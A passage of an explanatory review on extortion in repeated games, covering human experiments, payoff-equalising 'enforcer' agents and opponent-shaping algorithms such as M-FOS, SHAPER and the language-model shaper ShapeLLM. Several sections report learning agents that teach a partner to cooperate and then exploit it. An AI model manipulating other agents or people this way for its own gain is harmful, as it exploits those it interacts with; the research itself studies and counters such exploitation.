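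A victim of a fixed extortioner gets a higher payoff by yielding than by continuing the conflict. If the extortioner also adjusts its strategy in response to its own payoff, a victim who is slow to accept a small gain may get better terms than one who accepts it immediately. People who kept refusing an extortioner in the laboratory may therefore have been following a habit that often benefits them against partners who can change.

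### The 2014 data again

McAvoy and colleagues used the 2014 experiment to test whether people learn selfishly. Against both the strong extortioner and the strong generous program, a subject earned a third of a cent for each cent that cooperating added to the program's earnings. A selfish learner should learn to cooperate with both. A fairness-minded learner should cooperate fully only with the generous program, because a subject and an extortioner earn equal payoffs only if the subject always defects. Their simulated learners behaved this way over 100 opportunities to revise a strategy.

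The people behaved more like the fairness-minded learners:

| Cooperation by subjects | Strong extortioner | Strong generous program |
|---|---|---|
| First three rounds | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| Last three rounds | 33.3% | 85.4% |
| All 60 rounds | 29.6% | 70.3% |

Both groups began at the same level of cooperation, so initial cooperativeness can't explain the gap. With the two mild programs, where fairness and profit conflict less, subjects cooperated in 39.5 per cent of rounds with the extortioner and 64.8 per cent with the generous program. That difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063).

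The data are strong evidence against the selfish learner that McAvoy and colleagues simulated, which compares the long-run payoffs of two strategies without error. They are weaker evidence against a selfish person who has to estimate those payoffs from 60 rounds of partly random play, because the generous program was easier to learn from. McAvoy and colleagues add that the gap disappears when people know they are playing a computer and fairness matters less. That is true of Wang and colleagues' 500-round game, but in their 60-round game informed subjects still cooperated less with the extortioner. Fairness probably explains part of the gap, but the experiment can't show how much.

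### Learning to enforce equal payoffs

A learner could also protect itself by finding a strategy that ties its payoff to its partner's. Press and Dyson's formulas give such strategies when the same game repeats unchanged, but in many interactions the payoffs depend on a state that can change between rounds, through the players' actions or by chance. McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) extended ZD strategies to these *stochastic games* in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*.

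Their method works like a running account between the players. Suppose X wants equal payoffs. After each round, one player may be ahead by some amount, the gap r_X − r_Y. X needs a function ψ, which assigns a number to each combination of the current state and X's action, such that

gap = ψ(now) − λ × expected ψ(next round) − (1 − λ) × expected ψ(first round),

where λ is the probability of another round. The equation must hold in every state, whatever Y does. When the gaps are added up over the match, each round's ψ(next round) cancels the following round's ψ(now). The last term cancels what remains of the first round, so the expected total is zero.

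Tit for tat shows how this works in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. On the conventional payoffs, each cooperation shifts the gap by five points in the other player's favour. Here ψ is −5 when X cooperates and 0 when it defects. If Y alone cooperates, X is five points ahead, and tit for tat returns those points by cooperating in the next round. If X alone cooperates, it is five points behind and defects next. The players' payoffs balance exactly if play is endless, and nearly so if λ is close to 1. In a game that changes state, X may not be able to return the points in the next round, so ψ can carry the imbalance forward until it can.

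McAvoy and colleagues use neural networks to learn both ψ and the strategy of an agent they call an *enforcer*, instead of solving this equation by hand. After each round, the enforcer measures how far the equation is from balancing and adjusts both networks only to reduce this error, never to raise its own score. They trained it against 100 randomly chosen fixed opponents in turn, for an average of 100 rounds each.

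In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the enforcer learned something close to tit for tat. Before training, an opponent could get a wide range of payoffs at the enforcer's expense. Afterwards, almost every possible pair of payoffs lay near the line from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so an opponent could raise its payoff only by raising the enforcer's. The enforcer did equally well in a game with two alternating states, where a red and a blue player decide whether to pick up coins of the other's colour. Picking up these coins harms the other player.

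The enforcer also worked in a donation game with two levels of cooperation, where the milder level gave a larger net benefit (3 − 1 = 2 points, against 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 for the stronger level). When it aimed only for equal payoffs, it gave a selfish opponent a reason to choose the milder level. McAvoy and colleagues then tried a generous payoff relation that no strategy can enforce in this game. The enforcer didn't achieve it, but the strategy it learned still made mild cooperation the opponent's best outcome.

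In a third test, a prisoner's dilemma alternated with periods in which nothing was at stake, and the enforcer played against a selfish gradient learner. Average payoffs over 100 runs rose slowly. In some runs the players quickly reached cooperation, but in others the selfish learner failed to learn to cooperate even though the enforcer had already aligned their payoffs.

Once it has trained and fixed its strategy, an enforcer has some protection against both kinds of exploitation. Its opponent can't extract a larger share, either with a fixed extortionate strategy or by changing its policy, because the payoffs stay equal whatever the opponent does. But both payoffs can be low. An enforcer that meets a fixed extortioner ends up near mutual defection, as tit for tat does. McAvoy and colleagues describe the drawback as the agent effectively removing itself from the game, because it has to keep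 to its strategy and rely on its opponent to raise both payoffs. The method also requires the agent to observe its opponent's rewards. Equal payoffs are a reasonable standard of fairness only when the two players' positions are interchangeable. All the tests used small games.

### What resistance costs and when it pays

Against an extortioner that never adapts, all these forms of resistance score less than giving in. A partner who gives in to the χ = 3 extortioner averages 1.91 points, while the generous unbending player from the first table gets 1.40 and tit for tat gets 1.00. A learner concerned only with fairness would also end at 1.00, the only equal payoff available. In each case the extortioner loses three times as much as its partner, but the partner gains nothing from this if the extortioner doesn't respond to its losses.

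If the extortioner will eventually offer fair terms, a player can score more over the match by resisting than by giving in. Compared with giving in, the unbending player loses 0.51 points a round while it waits and gains 1.09 a round afterwards, so it comes out ahead if the extortioner concedes before about 68 per cent of the match is over. For a player who refuses to cooperate at all, the threshold is about 55 per cent. The unbending player loses less while it waits, but it also puts less pressure on the extortioner. Offering fair terms would raise the extortioner's average by 0.8 points against the unbending player and by 2 points against a player who has stopped cooperating.

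Refusal therefore works best against an extortioner that learns from its own payoff, learns faster than its partner gives in, and expects a long match. An extortioner that can't or won't change wins against a partner that adapts. People gave in more often when they could see that the extortioner was committed or when they had more to lose by resisting. In the trust game in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, players who extorted but still cooperated in more than 75 per cent of rounds got more cooperation when their partners could see their full record than when they could see only the last move. When players submitted their strategies in advance, cooperating in more than 50 per cent of rounds was enough. In Hilbe and colleagues' experiment on asymmetric power, the threat of replacement gave partners more to lose by resisting, even against extortioners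 who could have changed strategy.

A victim often can't tell whether an extortioner is learning slowly or will never change, because the two behave much alike. Refusing to give in also works well only if the extortioner can see that the victim is committed to it. An extortioner that expects the victim to give in has reason to wait, and if both keep waiting, both lose. When the unbending player faces an extortioner fixed at χ = 3, it keeps getting 1.40 points a round and the extortioner 2.20, although both could have had 3.

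## 2017 to 2022: Learning algorithms discover how to exploit naive learners

Theorists and experimenters supplied most of the extortionate strategies described so far. Machine-learning researchers came to the subject while trying to stop independent learners from ending up in mutual defection. In 2017, Foerster and colleagues proposed giving an agent a model of how its partner learns. Such an agent can teach its partner to cooperate, but it can also find the smallest reward for which the partner will still cooperate. By 2022, an algorithm had learned to extort without being given an extortionate strategy.

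### One update ahead

Foerster and colleagues' algorithm, *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA), looks for the change in its own policy that would raise its payoff after its partner has made one more naive update. In the notation used earlier, LOLA climbs

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), with Δθ² = η∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²),

where η is the partner's step size and ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to the partner's policy θ². For small updates, this is roughly V¹(θ¹, θ²) + Δθ² · ∇₂V¹(θ¹, θ²). The second term multiplies the partner's expected move by the benefit of that move to LOLA.

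The partner's update depends on θ¹, because LOLA's policy sets the slope that the partner follows. LOLA can therefore raise the second term by changing its own policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA benefits when the partner cooperates more, and it can make cooperation worthwhile for the partner by reciprocating. An earlier method by Chongjie Zhang and Victor Lesser also predicted the partner's next update, but treated that update as fixed, without accounting for how its own policy could influence it.

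LOLA does more to help a naive learner avoid mutual defection than to exploit it. In Foerster and colleagues' test, on the (0, −1, −2, −3) scale, LOLA averaged −1.28 against a naive learner, which averaged −1.54. Lu and colleagues later got nearly the same result, −1.30 for LOLA and −1.52 for the learner. LOLA gains about one and a half times as much over mutual defection as the learner does, but the learner still does much better than the −1.98 it gets with another naive learner. Even this modest advantage may depend on the set-up, since LOLA averaged −1.36 and the learner −1.38 when Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023) ran the same pairing in *Meta-Value Learning*.

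Looking only one update ahead limits how much LOLA can exploit a naive learner. LOLA counts only the payoff after the next update, so it doesn't favor a policy that lowers its payoff now but raises it ten updates later. It also ignores its own later changes. Cooijmans and colleagues point out that methods of this kind in effect assume their own policies stay fixed, so LOLA can't plan to win the learner's cooperation and then withdraw its own. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) describe a different weakness, calling LOLA "arrogant" because it assumes that it can shape its partner without having to adapt to the partner's shaping. That assumption causes trouble when the partner is also a shaper, but it is correct for a naive learner, so it can't explain LOLA's small advantage here.

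To look further ahead, the same method has to differentiate through many of the partner's updates in sequence. This quickly becomes intractable, and the derivatives are noisy when agents have to estimate them from play. The method also requires knowing the partner's payoffs and learning rule.

### A game whose moves are policies

Lu and colleagues avoided these derivatives in 2022 by treating the whole learning process as a game in its own right. They called their method *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (M-FOS). One step of this meta-game is an entire episode of the prisoner's dilemma:

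- The state is the pair of policies that the two players used in the last episode.
- The action is the policy that M-FOS will use in the next episode. It is a memory-one strategy with a fifth probability for the opening move.
- The reward is M-FOS's payoff in that episode.

The learner makes one gradient update between episodes, and a run lasts 100 updates. M-FOS tries to maximise its total payoff over the run, so it can accept a loss in one episode if this changes the learner in a way that increases M-FOS's later payoffs.

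A small neural network with one hidden layer chooses the action. Lu and colleagues trained it with two methods and reported the better result for each pairing. One was *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes a choice more likely if it led to higher payoffs than expected. The other was a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to many copies of the network and keeps the best. Both methods require only observations of what happens after each choice. They don't differentiate through the learner's update or require information about its payoffs or how it learns.

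M-FOS has much more experience than the learners it faces. It trains over many thousands of complete runs against learners that start from random policies and all use the same rule and step size. Each learner then faces the trained M-FOS with no experience. In the small games, M-FOS also receives the learner's exact policy.

### Three games that separate the mechanisms

Lu and colleagues tested M-FOS on the prisoner's dilemma and two other games. In *matching pennies*, each player shows heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point to the other if they differ. In *chicken*, two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, they each get 0, and if both go straight, they each get −100.

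The table gives average payoffs per round, with the shaper's first.

| Game | Two naive learners | LOLA and a naive learner | M-FOS and a naive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −1.98 each | −1.30, −1.52 | −0.51, −2.14 |
| Matching pennies | 0 each | 0.02, −0.02 | 0.20, −0.20 |
| Chicken | 0 each | 0.94, −0.97 | 0.97, −1.03 |

In chicken, the shaper can exploit the learner with a fixed policy. If the shaper always goes straight, the learner's best reply is to swerve and accept a payoff of −1. LOLA gets nearly as much as M-FOS here, because the benefit of going straight appears after a single learner update.

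In matching pennies, by contrast, a player who shows heads at random half the time breaks even on average against any opponent, so no fixed policy can win anything from a learner that finds the best reply to it. Cooijmans and colleagues note that Press and Dyson's kind of extortion is impossible here because the game is zero-sum, and that any gain must come from exploiting the learning process. LOLA gradually moves towards showing heads half the time and wins almost nothing. M-FOS keeps changing its policy so that the learner is always adjusting to the previous one, and wins a fifth of a point per round.

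The prisoner's dilemma allows both kinds of exploitation, but no fixed policy can hold a learner below an average of −2 once the learner has found its best reply, because always defecting earns at least −2 in every round. This also caps the shaper's average payoff at −0.5. Relative to −2, the shaper's gain plus half the learner's gain is 1.5 when the learner cooperates, whether or not the shaper does, and 0 otherwise. If the learner's average gain is at least zero, the shaper's therefore can't exceed 1.5. M-FOS averaged −0.51 over entire runs, including the early episodes before the learner had started to cooperate.

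### Teaching cooperation and then withdrawing it

Lu and colleagues plotted M-FOS's policies during a run against a naive learner. M-FOS first played tit for tat until the learner was cooperating often enough. It then alternated between a policy that resembled extortion and one that defected. Cooperating still increased the learner's reward under the first policy but not under the second, so the learner's cooperation rose and fell with each switch.

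At every update, the learner moved towards a better reply to the policy it had just faced. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* attributes the learner's score of −2.14 to gradient updates that were too slow to reach the best response in a single step. By the time the learner had learned to defend itself against defection, M-FOS had taught it to cooperate again.

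A simple example, which doesn't reproduce Lu and colleagues' experiment, shows how this works. It uses the conventional payoffs and a learner that cooperates in every round with the same probability q. Episodes are long, and after each one the learner makes a naive update with step size α, keeping q between 0 and 1.

If the shaper plays tit for tat, the earlier formula gives both players an average payoff of 1 + 3q − q². The slope is 3 − 2q, which is never below 1, so the learner always gains by cooperating more. With α = 0.1, a learner that starts by always defecting reaches full cooperation in five updates, passing through q = 0.30, 0.54, 0.73 and 0.89.

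The shaper now switches to constant defection. The learner averages 1 − q and the shaper 1 + 4q, so in the first episode the learner gets 0 and the shaper gets 5. The learner's slope is −1, so q falls by α after each episode. The learner takes 1/α episodes to stop cooperating, and in each it earns less than 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

| Step size α | Updates to learn full cooperation | Episodes below P after the switch | Learner's total loss | Shaper's total gain |
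|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 5.5 | 22 |
| 0.02 | 27 | 50 | 25.5 | 102 |

The last two columns show each player's average payoff per round minus P, summed over the episodes after the switch. A smaller step size makes the profitable period longer, but the shaper also needs longer to teach the learner to cooperate.

The shaper can alternate between an episode of defection and an episode of tit for tat instead of waiting until the learner has stopped cooperating. With α = 0.1, this keeps q between 0.9 and 1, and the shaper averages about 3.95 and the learner 1.45. A fixed extortioner with χ = 5 gets almost the same against a full cooperator, 3.94, but the cooperator gets more than the learner does, 1.59.

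If the shaper defects for two episodes after each episode of tit for tat, the learner's average over the cycle can fall below P. For step sizes up to ¼, q settles into a cycle of ½ + 2α, ½ + α and ½. The learner averages 13/12 − α and the shaper 11/4 + 4α. With α = 0.1, these averages are 0.98 and 3.15. The shaper earns less than it would by alternating, so it has no incentive to drive this learner below P.

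In this cycle, a larger step size makes the learner worse off. The learner stops cooperating sooner, but it also reacts more strongly to a policy that the shaper is about to drop. With a step size of 1, the learner switches fully between cooperation and defection after each episode, based on the shaper's policy in that episode. A shaper that alternates between tit for tat and defection can then get the learner to cooperate only when the shaper defects, which gives the learner an average payoff of 0.5 and the shaper 3.

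Lu and colleagues' learner is more complicated because it has five probabilities and adjusts each one indirectly, by changing a number that a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve, converts into a probability. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, and its slope at a probability of 0.99 is about 1/25 of its slope at 0.5. A learner that has become almost certain to cooperate may therefore respond only weakly at first when its partner starts to defect, even if its step size is large.

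### Taking away the delay

Lu and colleagues tested whether M-FOS depended on the learner's delay by training it against an opponent that had no such delay. Before each episode, this opponent saw the policy M-FOS was about to use and took a thousand gradient steps towards the best reply. M-FOS could no longer gain by switching policies, because the opponent had already adjusted when play began.

M-FOS still scored higher, with an average of −0.71. Its learned policy kept the two players' payoffs close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as a fixed extortionate ZD strategy would. The Cooperative AI Foundation says the policy always defects after the opponent defects, but cooperates only most of the time after the opponent cooperates.

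Lu and colleagues report only M-FOS's payoff for this pairing, but the opponent's can be calculated if it cooperated fully. M-FOS gained 1.29 above P. The same calculation that gave the −0.5 limit puts the opponent's gain at 2 × (1.5 − 1.29) = 0.42, for a payoff of −1.58 and an extortion factor of about 3. The opponent that looked ahead would therefore have earned about half a point more per round than the ordinary naive learner, while M-FOS earned 0.2 less than it did against the naive learner.

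| | Naive learner | Opponent that sees the next policy |
|---|---|---|
| When it adapts | After the episode, by one gradient step | Before the episode, by a thousand gradient steps |
| What M-FOS does | Teaches cooperation, then keeps switching policies | Approximates a fixed extortionate strategy |
| M-FOS's average | −0.51 | −0.71 |
| Opponent's average | −2.14 | −1.58, if it cooperates fully |

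M-FOS could in principle have demanded more than a factor of 3. It may have stopped there because larger demands weaken the opponent's incentive to cooperate, or because its training ended before it found the most profitable policy.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, reports that the researchers hadn't expected M-FOS to find extortion. The training contained no information about Press and Dyson's strategy. Lu and colleagues believe that M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to discover it, but simulated evolution had found it earlier, in Hilbe and colleagues' model of slowly evolving hosts. The discovery is less surprising in hindsight, because Press and Dyson had already shown that extortion does well against a partner that improves its own payoff, and M-FOS was searching the same space of one-round-memory strategies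 for the most profitable way to treat such a partner.

### How far below mutual defection?

The score of −2.14 is the most striking evidence that M-FOS leaves a learner worse off than mutual defection, but it isn't very robust. Lu and colleagues got it with PPO. With the genetic algorithm, M-FOS averaged about −0.75 and the learner −1.69, which is better than mutual defection. Cooijmans and colleagues then trained 30 new M-FOS models with Lu and colleagues' code and settings. M-FOS averaged −0.56 and the learner −2.02, with a standard error of 0.06 for the learner's score, which makes it indistinguishable from the −2 of mutual defection.

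The general pattern held in the repeat. M-FOS still took almost everything, and the learner gained nothing from a partner that had taught it to cooperate. The repeat supports a claim that the learner ends up at about the level of mutual defection, but doesn't establish that its average over a whole run is usually lower. The plots of M-FOS's switching show how the learner can fall below P for part of a run, but matching pennies is the better test of exploitation by delay. Cooijmans and colleagues got the same result there as the original, with M-FOS at 0.20 and the learner at −0.20.

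They also found an error in Lu and colleagues' matching pennies results for another algorithm, M-MAML. In this game, one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ. Lu and colleagues had trained M-MAML to play one side but tested it on both, so its scores in this game are meaningless. The error doesn't affect M-FOS's scores against naive learners.

### Foresight, control and sudden changes

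M-FOS looks much further ahead than LOLA. It can also replace its whole policy between episodes, whereas LOLA changes its policy by one gradient step at a time. Two other algorithms help to separate the effects of these two advantages.

Lu and colleagues built M-MAML for comparison. It chooses its starting policy by looking ahead over all 100 updates, but learns naively from then on. The starting policy was usually close to tit for tat.

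The other is Cooijmans and colleagues' own method, *Meta-Value Learning*, or MeVa. For any pair of policies, a neural network estimates the *meta-value*, the sum of the agent's payoffs over all future updates by both players, with later payoffs weighted less. MeVa then moves the agent's policy up the gradient of this estimate. With the weighting used in these tests, the horizon is about 20 updates. Like LOLA, MeVa takes one gradient step at a time and requires access to its partner's policy.

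The table gives results for the prisoner's dilemma against a naive learner.

| Algorithm | How far it looks ahead | What it can choose | Its average | Learner's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 1 update | One gradient step per update | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-MAML | 100 updates | Its starting policy only | −1.25 | −1.28 |
| MeVa | About 20 updates | One gradient step per update | −0.55 | −2.00 |
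| M-FOS | 100 updates | A new policy for every episode | −0.51 | −2.14 |

M-MAML looked as far ahead as M-FOS but scored hardly higher than its partner, because it couldn't change course once the learner had started to cooperate. MeVa scored nearly as high as M-FOS without sudden changes of policy. The combination of foresight and continuing control seems to be what matters. The MeVa figures come from a different set of experiments, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap between MeVa and LOLA is far larger than any difference between the two sets of results for the same pairing.

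MeVa used both mechanisms. It adopted an extortionate policy almost immediately, which led the learner to cooperate. It then appeared to use the learner's delay to reach an extremely high extortion factor and stay there. A shaper that can change its policy does better if it starts with a milder demand and raises it once the learner cooperates. In matching pennies, where only delay can help, MeVa won 0.24 points per round.

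*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) studied a shaper with foresight that keeps its policy fixed during each run while a naive learner makes 50 updates. An outer loop then improves the policy for the next run. After 10,000 such improvements, the shaper matched the best alternative in 11 of 12 two-player games. In the other game, the prisoner's dilemma, it clearly beat all the alternatives, including tit for tat, win-stay lose-shift and LOLA. The shaper can't switch policies to exploit the learner's delay in adapting, so the result shows how much it can gain from its choice of a fixed policy alone. The paper's charts for these games show the shaper's payoffs but not the learner's, so they don't reveal how much of the shaper's success came at the learner's expense.

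### What the shaper is trying to maximise

The same methods can benefit the learner if the shaper has a different goal. Balaguer and colleagues also trained a shaper to maximise a group's total earnings by dividing the proceeds of a common fund among its four members. Each member decided how much of their own money to contribute, and the fund multiplied contributions by 1.6. The shaper first trained with simulated learners and then managed the fund for 236 groups of people recruited online, ten rounds at a time. Its groups earned more than groups under other rules, such as equal shares or shares in proportion to contributions. The result for people is tentative because many participants dropped out and Balaguer and colleagues had to discard 39 per cent of the responses.

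The Cooperative AI Foundation describes a similar change to M-FOS. When its reward was the average of both players' payoffs instead of its own payoff, M-FOS led every opponent tested in the prisoner's dilemma to full mutual cooperation. The learners were as vulnerable as before and M-FOS could influence them just as much, so this is good evidence that the original exploitation came from the reward rather than from shaping itself. Changing the reward doesn't protect a learner from a shaper whose owner prefers the original one.

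### Larger games

Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS in the *Coin Game*, in which a red player and a blue player move around a three-by-three grid collecting red and blue coins. A player scores one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. If both players take every coin they can, each scores zero on average.

The learner here was a neural network trained with PPO. M-FOS no longer had access to the learner's policy and had to infer its behaviour from play in the last episode. M-FOS scored 44.26 and the learner scored −24.62, whereas two PPO learners playing each other scored 4.25 each. Over the run, the learner became more likely to cooperate by taking coins of its own colour, while M-FOS gained at its expense.

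These scores show that M-FOS doesn't need direct access to the learner's policy, but leave unclear how much of its gain came from shaping. The learner began each run untrained and made only 16 rounds of updates, whereas M-FOS could already collect coins. A skilled player who took every coin would also beat a beginner. The learner's growing preference for its own colour is therefore better evidence of shaping than the gap between the scores.

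The method also needs much more experience as games grow. In *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024) studied a simplified version of M-FOS that divides the possible policies into a finite grid. They proved an upper limit on how much experience this version needs to come close to the best way of shaping a naive learner. The limit grows exponentially with the number of situations and actions in the underlying game, and with the number of agents. In experiments with matching pennies, the experience this version needed also grew exponentially, though a cleverer method might need less. A strategy for the prisoner's dilemma takes only five probabilities, which M-FOS could choose directly, but it can't feasibly choose every weight of a large neural network. A shaper in a richer game therefore has to influence its partner through what it does during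 play.

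## 2023 to 2025: Exploitation by agents with memory and by language models

In the Coin Game, M-FOS used two networks, one to play and one to steer the learner. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, used a single small network that plays the game directly, takes only the moves as input, and keeps a memory of how the learner's behaviour has changed. Garcia Segura and colleagues then adapted the method to language models.

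### One network that remembers earlier episodes

Khan and colleagues' agent, SHAPER, is a *recurrent neural network*, which carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from one move to the next as a memory of play. Most recurrent players lose this memory when an episode ends, but SHAPER clears it only between *trials*, each of which is a long series of episodes with the same learner.

SHAPER remembers both the current episode, which Khan and colleagues call *history*, and previous episodes, which they call *context*. It uses history to reward or punish recent moves, as tit for tat does, and context to infer how the learner changes when it updates, without seeing the learner's parameters. Because one network handles both, SHAPER needs only 1,104 parameters in the matrix games, compared with 5,360 for M-FOS.

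SHAPER's weights change only between trials. An evolutionary method tries many random variants of the weights and shifts the weights towards those that earn the most over a trial. In the prisoner's dilemma, a trial lasted 100 episodes of 100 rounds, and training took 5,000 generations of 1,000 variants. Khan and colleagues then froze the weights and tested SHAPER against new learners.

Khan and colleagues ran two further tests of what SHAPER's memory adds. In matching pennies with two-round episodes, SHAPER won half a point a round with its full memory, but nothing when its memory was wiped after every episode. With 100-round episodes, it won half a point a round either way, because it could work out the learner's current habits within the episode. In the second test, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the learner stopped updating after two episodes. SHAPER then switched to the best reply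 to the frozen policy and averaged −0.8, while a shaper without memory kept trying to shape the learner and averaged −1.25.

### Lopsided games and games where both gain

Khan and colleagues tested SHAPER in five games against naive learners trained with PPO. The table gives the shaper's payoff first, per round in the first two games and per episode in the others. The shaper without memory is their version of Balaguer and colleagues' fixed-policy shaper.

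| | SHAPER | M-FOS | Shaper without memory | Two naive learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.1, −2.8 | −0.6, −2.3 | −1.0, −1.3 | −2.0, −2.0 |
| Matching pennies | 0.9, −0.9 | 0.8, −0.8 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Coin Game | 4.63, −3.35 | 3.13, 2.27 | 5.44, −4.17 | 0.47, 0.26 |
| Prisoner's dilemma on a grid | 22.44, 21.49 | 15.49, 23.88 | 16.16, 24.35 | 5.56, 5.56 |
| Matching pennies on a grid | 0.14, −0.14 | 0.11, −0.11 | 0.00, 0.00 | −0.10, 0.10 |

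In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are evenly spaced (0, −1, −2, −3), so the two average payoffs determine how often each player cooperated. The learner cooperated in nearly every round and SHAPER in about one round in ten. The learner would have earned at least −2 a round by always defecting, so it lost at least 0.8 a round by cooperating.

The shaper without memory took much less. It gained 1.0 over mutual defection and the learner gained 0.7, as expected from mild extortion by a fixed strategy. In matching pennies, where a fixed strategy has nothing to extort, it won nothing. A shaper therefore needs memory to exploit a learner's delay in adapting, but not to get a larger share through fixed extortion.

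Scores in the Coin Game were also lopsided, but skill might explain part of the gap, as it might have for M-FOS. Khan and colleagues found that an experienced player could take all the coins before a beginner reached them, which left the beginner with nothing to learn from. They centred the learner's view of the grid on itself, which allowed it to learn even against a skilled opponent. When they tested new learners against a naive learner that had finished training, the trained player scored 0.70 and the new one −0.30, so skill alone accounts for only a small part of the −3.35 that learners scored against SHAPER.

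SHAPER's play in the Coin Game also looks like shaping. In early episodes it sometimes left the learner's coins alone, more often when the learner had just taken a coin of its own colour. As the learner came to prefer its own colour, SHAPER increasingly took coins of both colours. It still cooperated about a quarter of the time after exploiting the learner, and Khan and colleagues suggest that without this occasional reward the learner would have gone back to defecting. When Khan and colleagues extended the trial to 5,000 episodes, the learner's average score fell to −4.84. These averages overstate the typical loss, since the median learner in the main test scored −1.73.

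The Coin Game is a poor test of memory, however, because the positions on the grid often show what the players have just done. For instance, when both players and a coin are on the same square, one player has usually gone after the other's coin. This is why the shaper without memory did as well as SHAPER in this game.

Both players gained in the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, the players move around an eight-by-eight grid collecting Cooperate coins and Defect coins, and either can end the encounter by hitting the other with a beam. Both then receive payoffs as if each had cooperated with a probability equal to the fraction of its coins that are Cooperate coins. The coins reappear and a new encounter begins.

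SHAPER first collected almost all the coins, especially the Defect coins, which left the learner mostly Cooperate coins. The learner earned some reward from these and began to seek them out. By the end, about 60 per cent of the learner's coins and 40 per cent of SHAPER's were Cooperate coins, compared with about 10 per cent for two naive learners. Both players earned roughly four times as much as two naive learners. M-FOS and the shaper without memory ended up earning much less than the learners they had shaped.

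SHAPER was still maximising only its own payoff, so its goal can't explain why this learner did so well, but the rules of the game may. The players can score only when both have collected a coin, so a shaper gains from a partner that learns quickly and interacts often. A learner that got almost nothing from these interactions would have little reason to collect coins, whereas in the ordinary dilemma it has to play every round.

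### Memory written into a prompt

Transformers, the usual kind of language model, have no hidden state that lasts from one episode to the next. In October 2025, Garcia Segura and colleagues introduced ShapeLLM, which instead puts the shaper's memory into its prompt. Before each move, the prompt describes the game, gives both players' last moves, and lists how often each outcome has occurred in the trial so far, for example "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". These counts keep the prompt short, since a full record would grow with every round.

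Both the shaper and the learner were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, the two-billion-parameter model that Garcia Segura and colleagues had also used for their pairs of naive learners. Each move was a single token, such as C or D. Any other token incurred a penalty, and the round didn't count. The learner's prompt described the game and only the previous round.

A trial had five episodes of 20 rounds, played in five parallel copies. After each episode, the learner updated its weights with PPO to raise its payoff per episode. The shaper updated only after the trial, to raise its total payoff over all five episodes. Like M-FOS, it could therefore accept early losses for later gains. The learner kept training alongside the shaper from one trial to the next, unlike SHAPER's learners, which started afresh in each trial. After training, each pair played 100 games.

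The table gives average payoffs per round. In a *stag hunt*, two hunters do best if both hunt stag, but hunting hare is safer because a hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing.

| Game | Payoffs | Learner with another naive learner | Learner with a shaper | Shaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | (T, R, P, S) = (4, 3, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 3.96 |
| Chicken | Both swerve: 2 each. One swerves: 1 for that player, 3 for the other. Neither swerves: −5 each | 2.00 | 1.01 | 2.98 |
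| Matching pennies | Winner 1, loser −1 | 0.03 | −0.99 | 0.99 |
| Stag hunt | Both hunt stag: 4 each. Both hunt hare: 1 each. One of each: 0 for stag, 3 for hare | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified dilemma | As in the prisoner's dilemma, but the shaper gets 6 for mutual cooperation | 1.00 | 2.86 | 5.88 |

The result in chicken is the least surprising, since a shaper can hold the learner to 1 just by always going straight. Two naive learners also end with one swerving and the other going straight. Each of them gets 1 in some runs and 3 in others, for an average of 2.00, whereas the shaper always got 3.

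In the stag hunt, nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hare, while every pair with a shaper settled on stag. The shaper and the learner had the same payoffs in this game, so the shaper helped the learner by pursuing its own interest. In the modified dilemma, the extra reward made mutual cooperation the shaper's best outcome, and the learner's payoff nearly tripled.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. In a single round, that reward makes cooperation the shaper's best move whatever the learner does, and the learner's best reply is then to defect. M-FOS had reached full mutual cooperation when rewarded with the average of the two payoffs, an equivalent goal. The learner's defection therefore isn't inevitable if the shaper has enough foresight.

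### Other prompts, other starting points

A language model may choose one answer more often because of how the question is worded or which letters stand for the moves. Garcia Segura and colleagues used this to create learners with different starting policies. They calculated the model's choices for 325 pairs of capital letters and picked pairs that made it cooperate about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, these learners ended with 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 points respectively. The shaper reduced its cooperation more slowly against learners that started out less cooperative.

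Two other versions of the prompt also led to exploitation, though less of it in one case:

| Shaper's average, learner's average | Payoffs set out as a table | Moves listed in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.50, 0.53 | 3.99, 0.02 |
| Matching pennies | 0.94, −0.94 | 0.98, −0.98 |
| Chicken | 2.99, 1.01 | 2.77, 1.23 |

These tests are less independent than they look, because Garcia Segura and colleagues adjusted the shaper's training settings for each game and often for each type of opponent. The default settings had produced very different outcomes from run to run. The results therefore show that a shaper can exploit each of these learners when tuned to do so, but not that one shaper could exploit them all.

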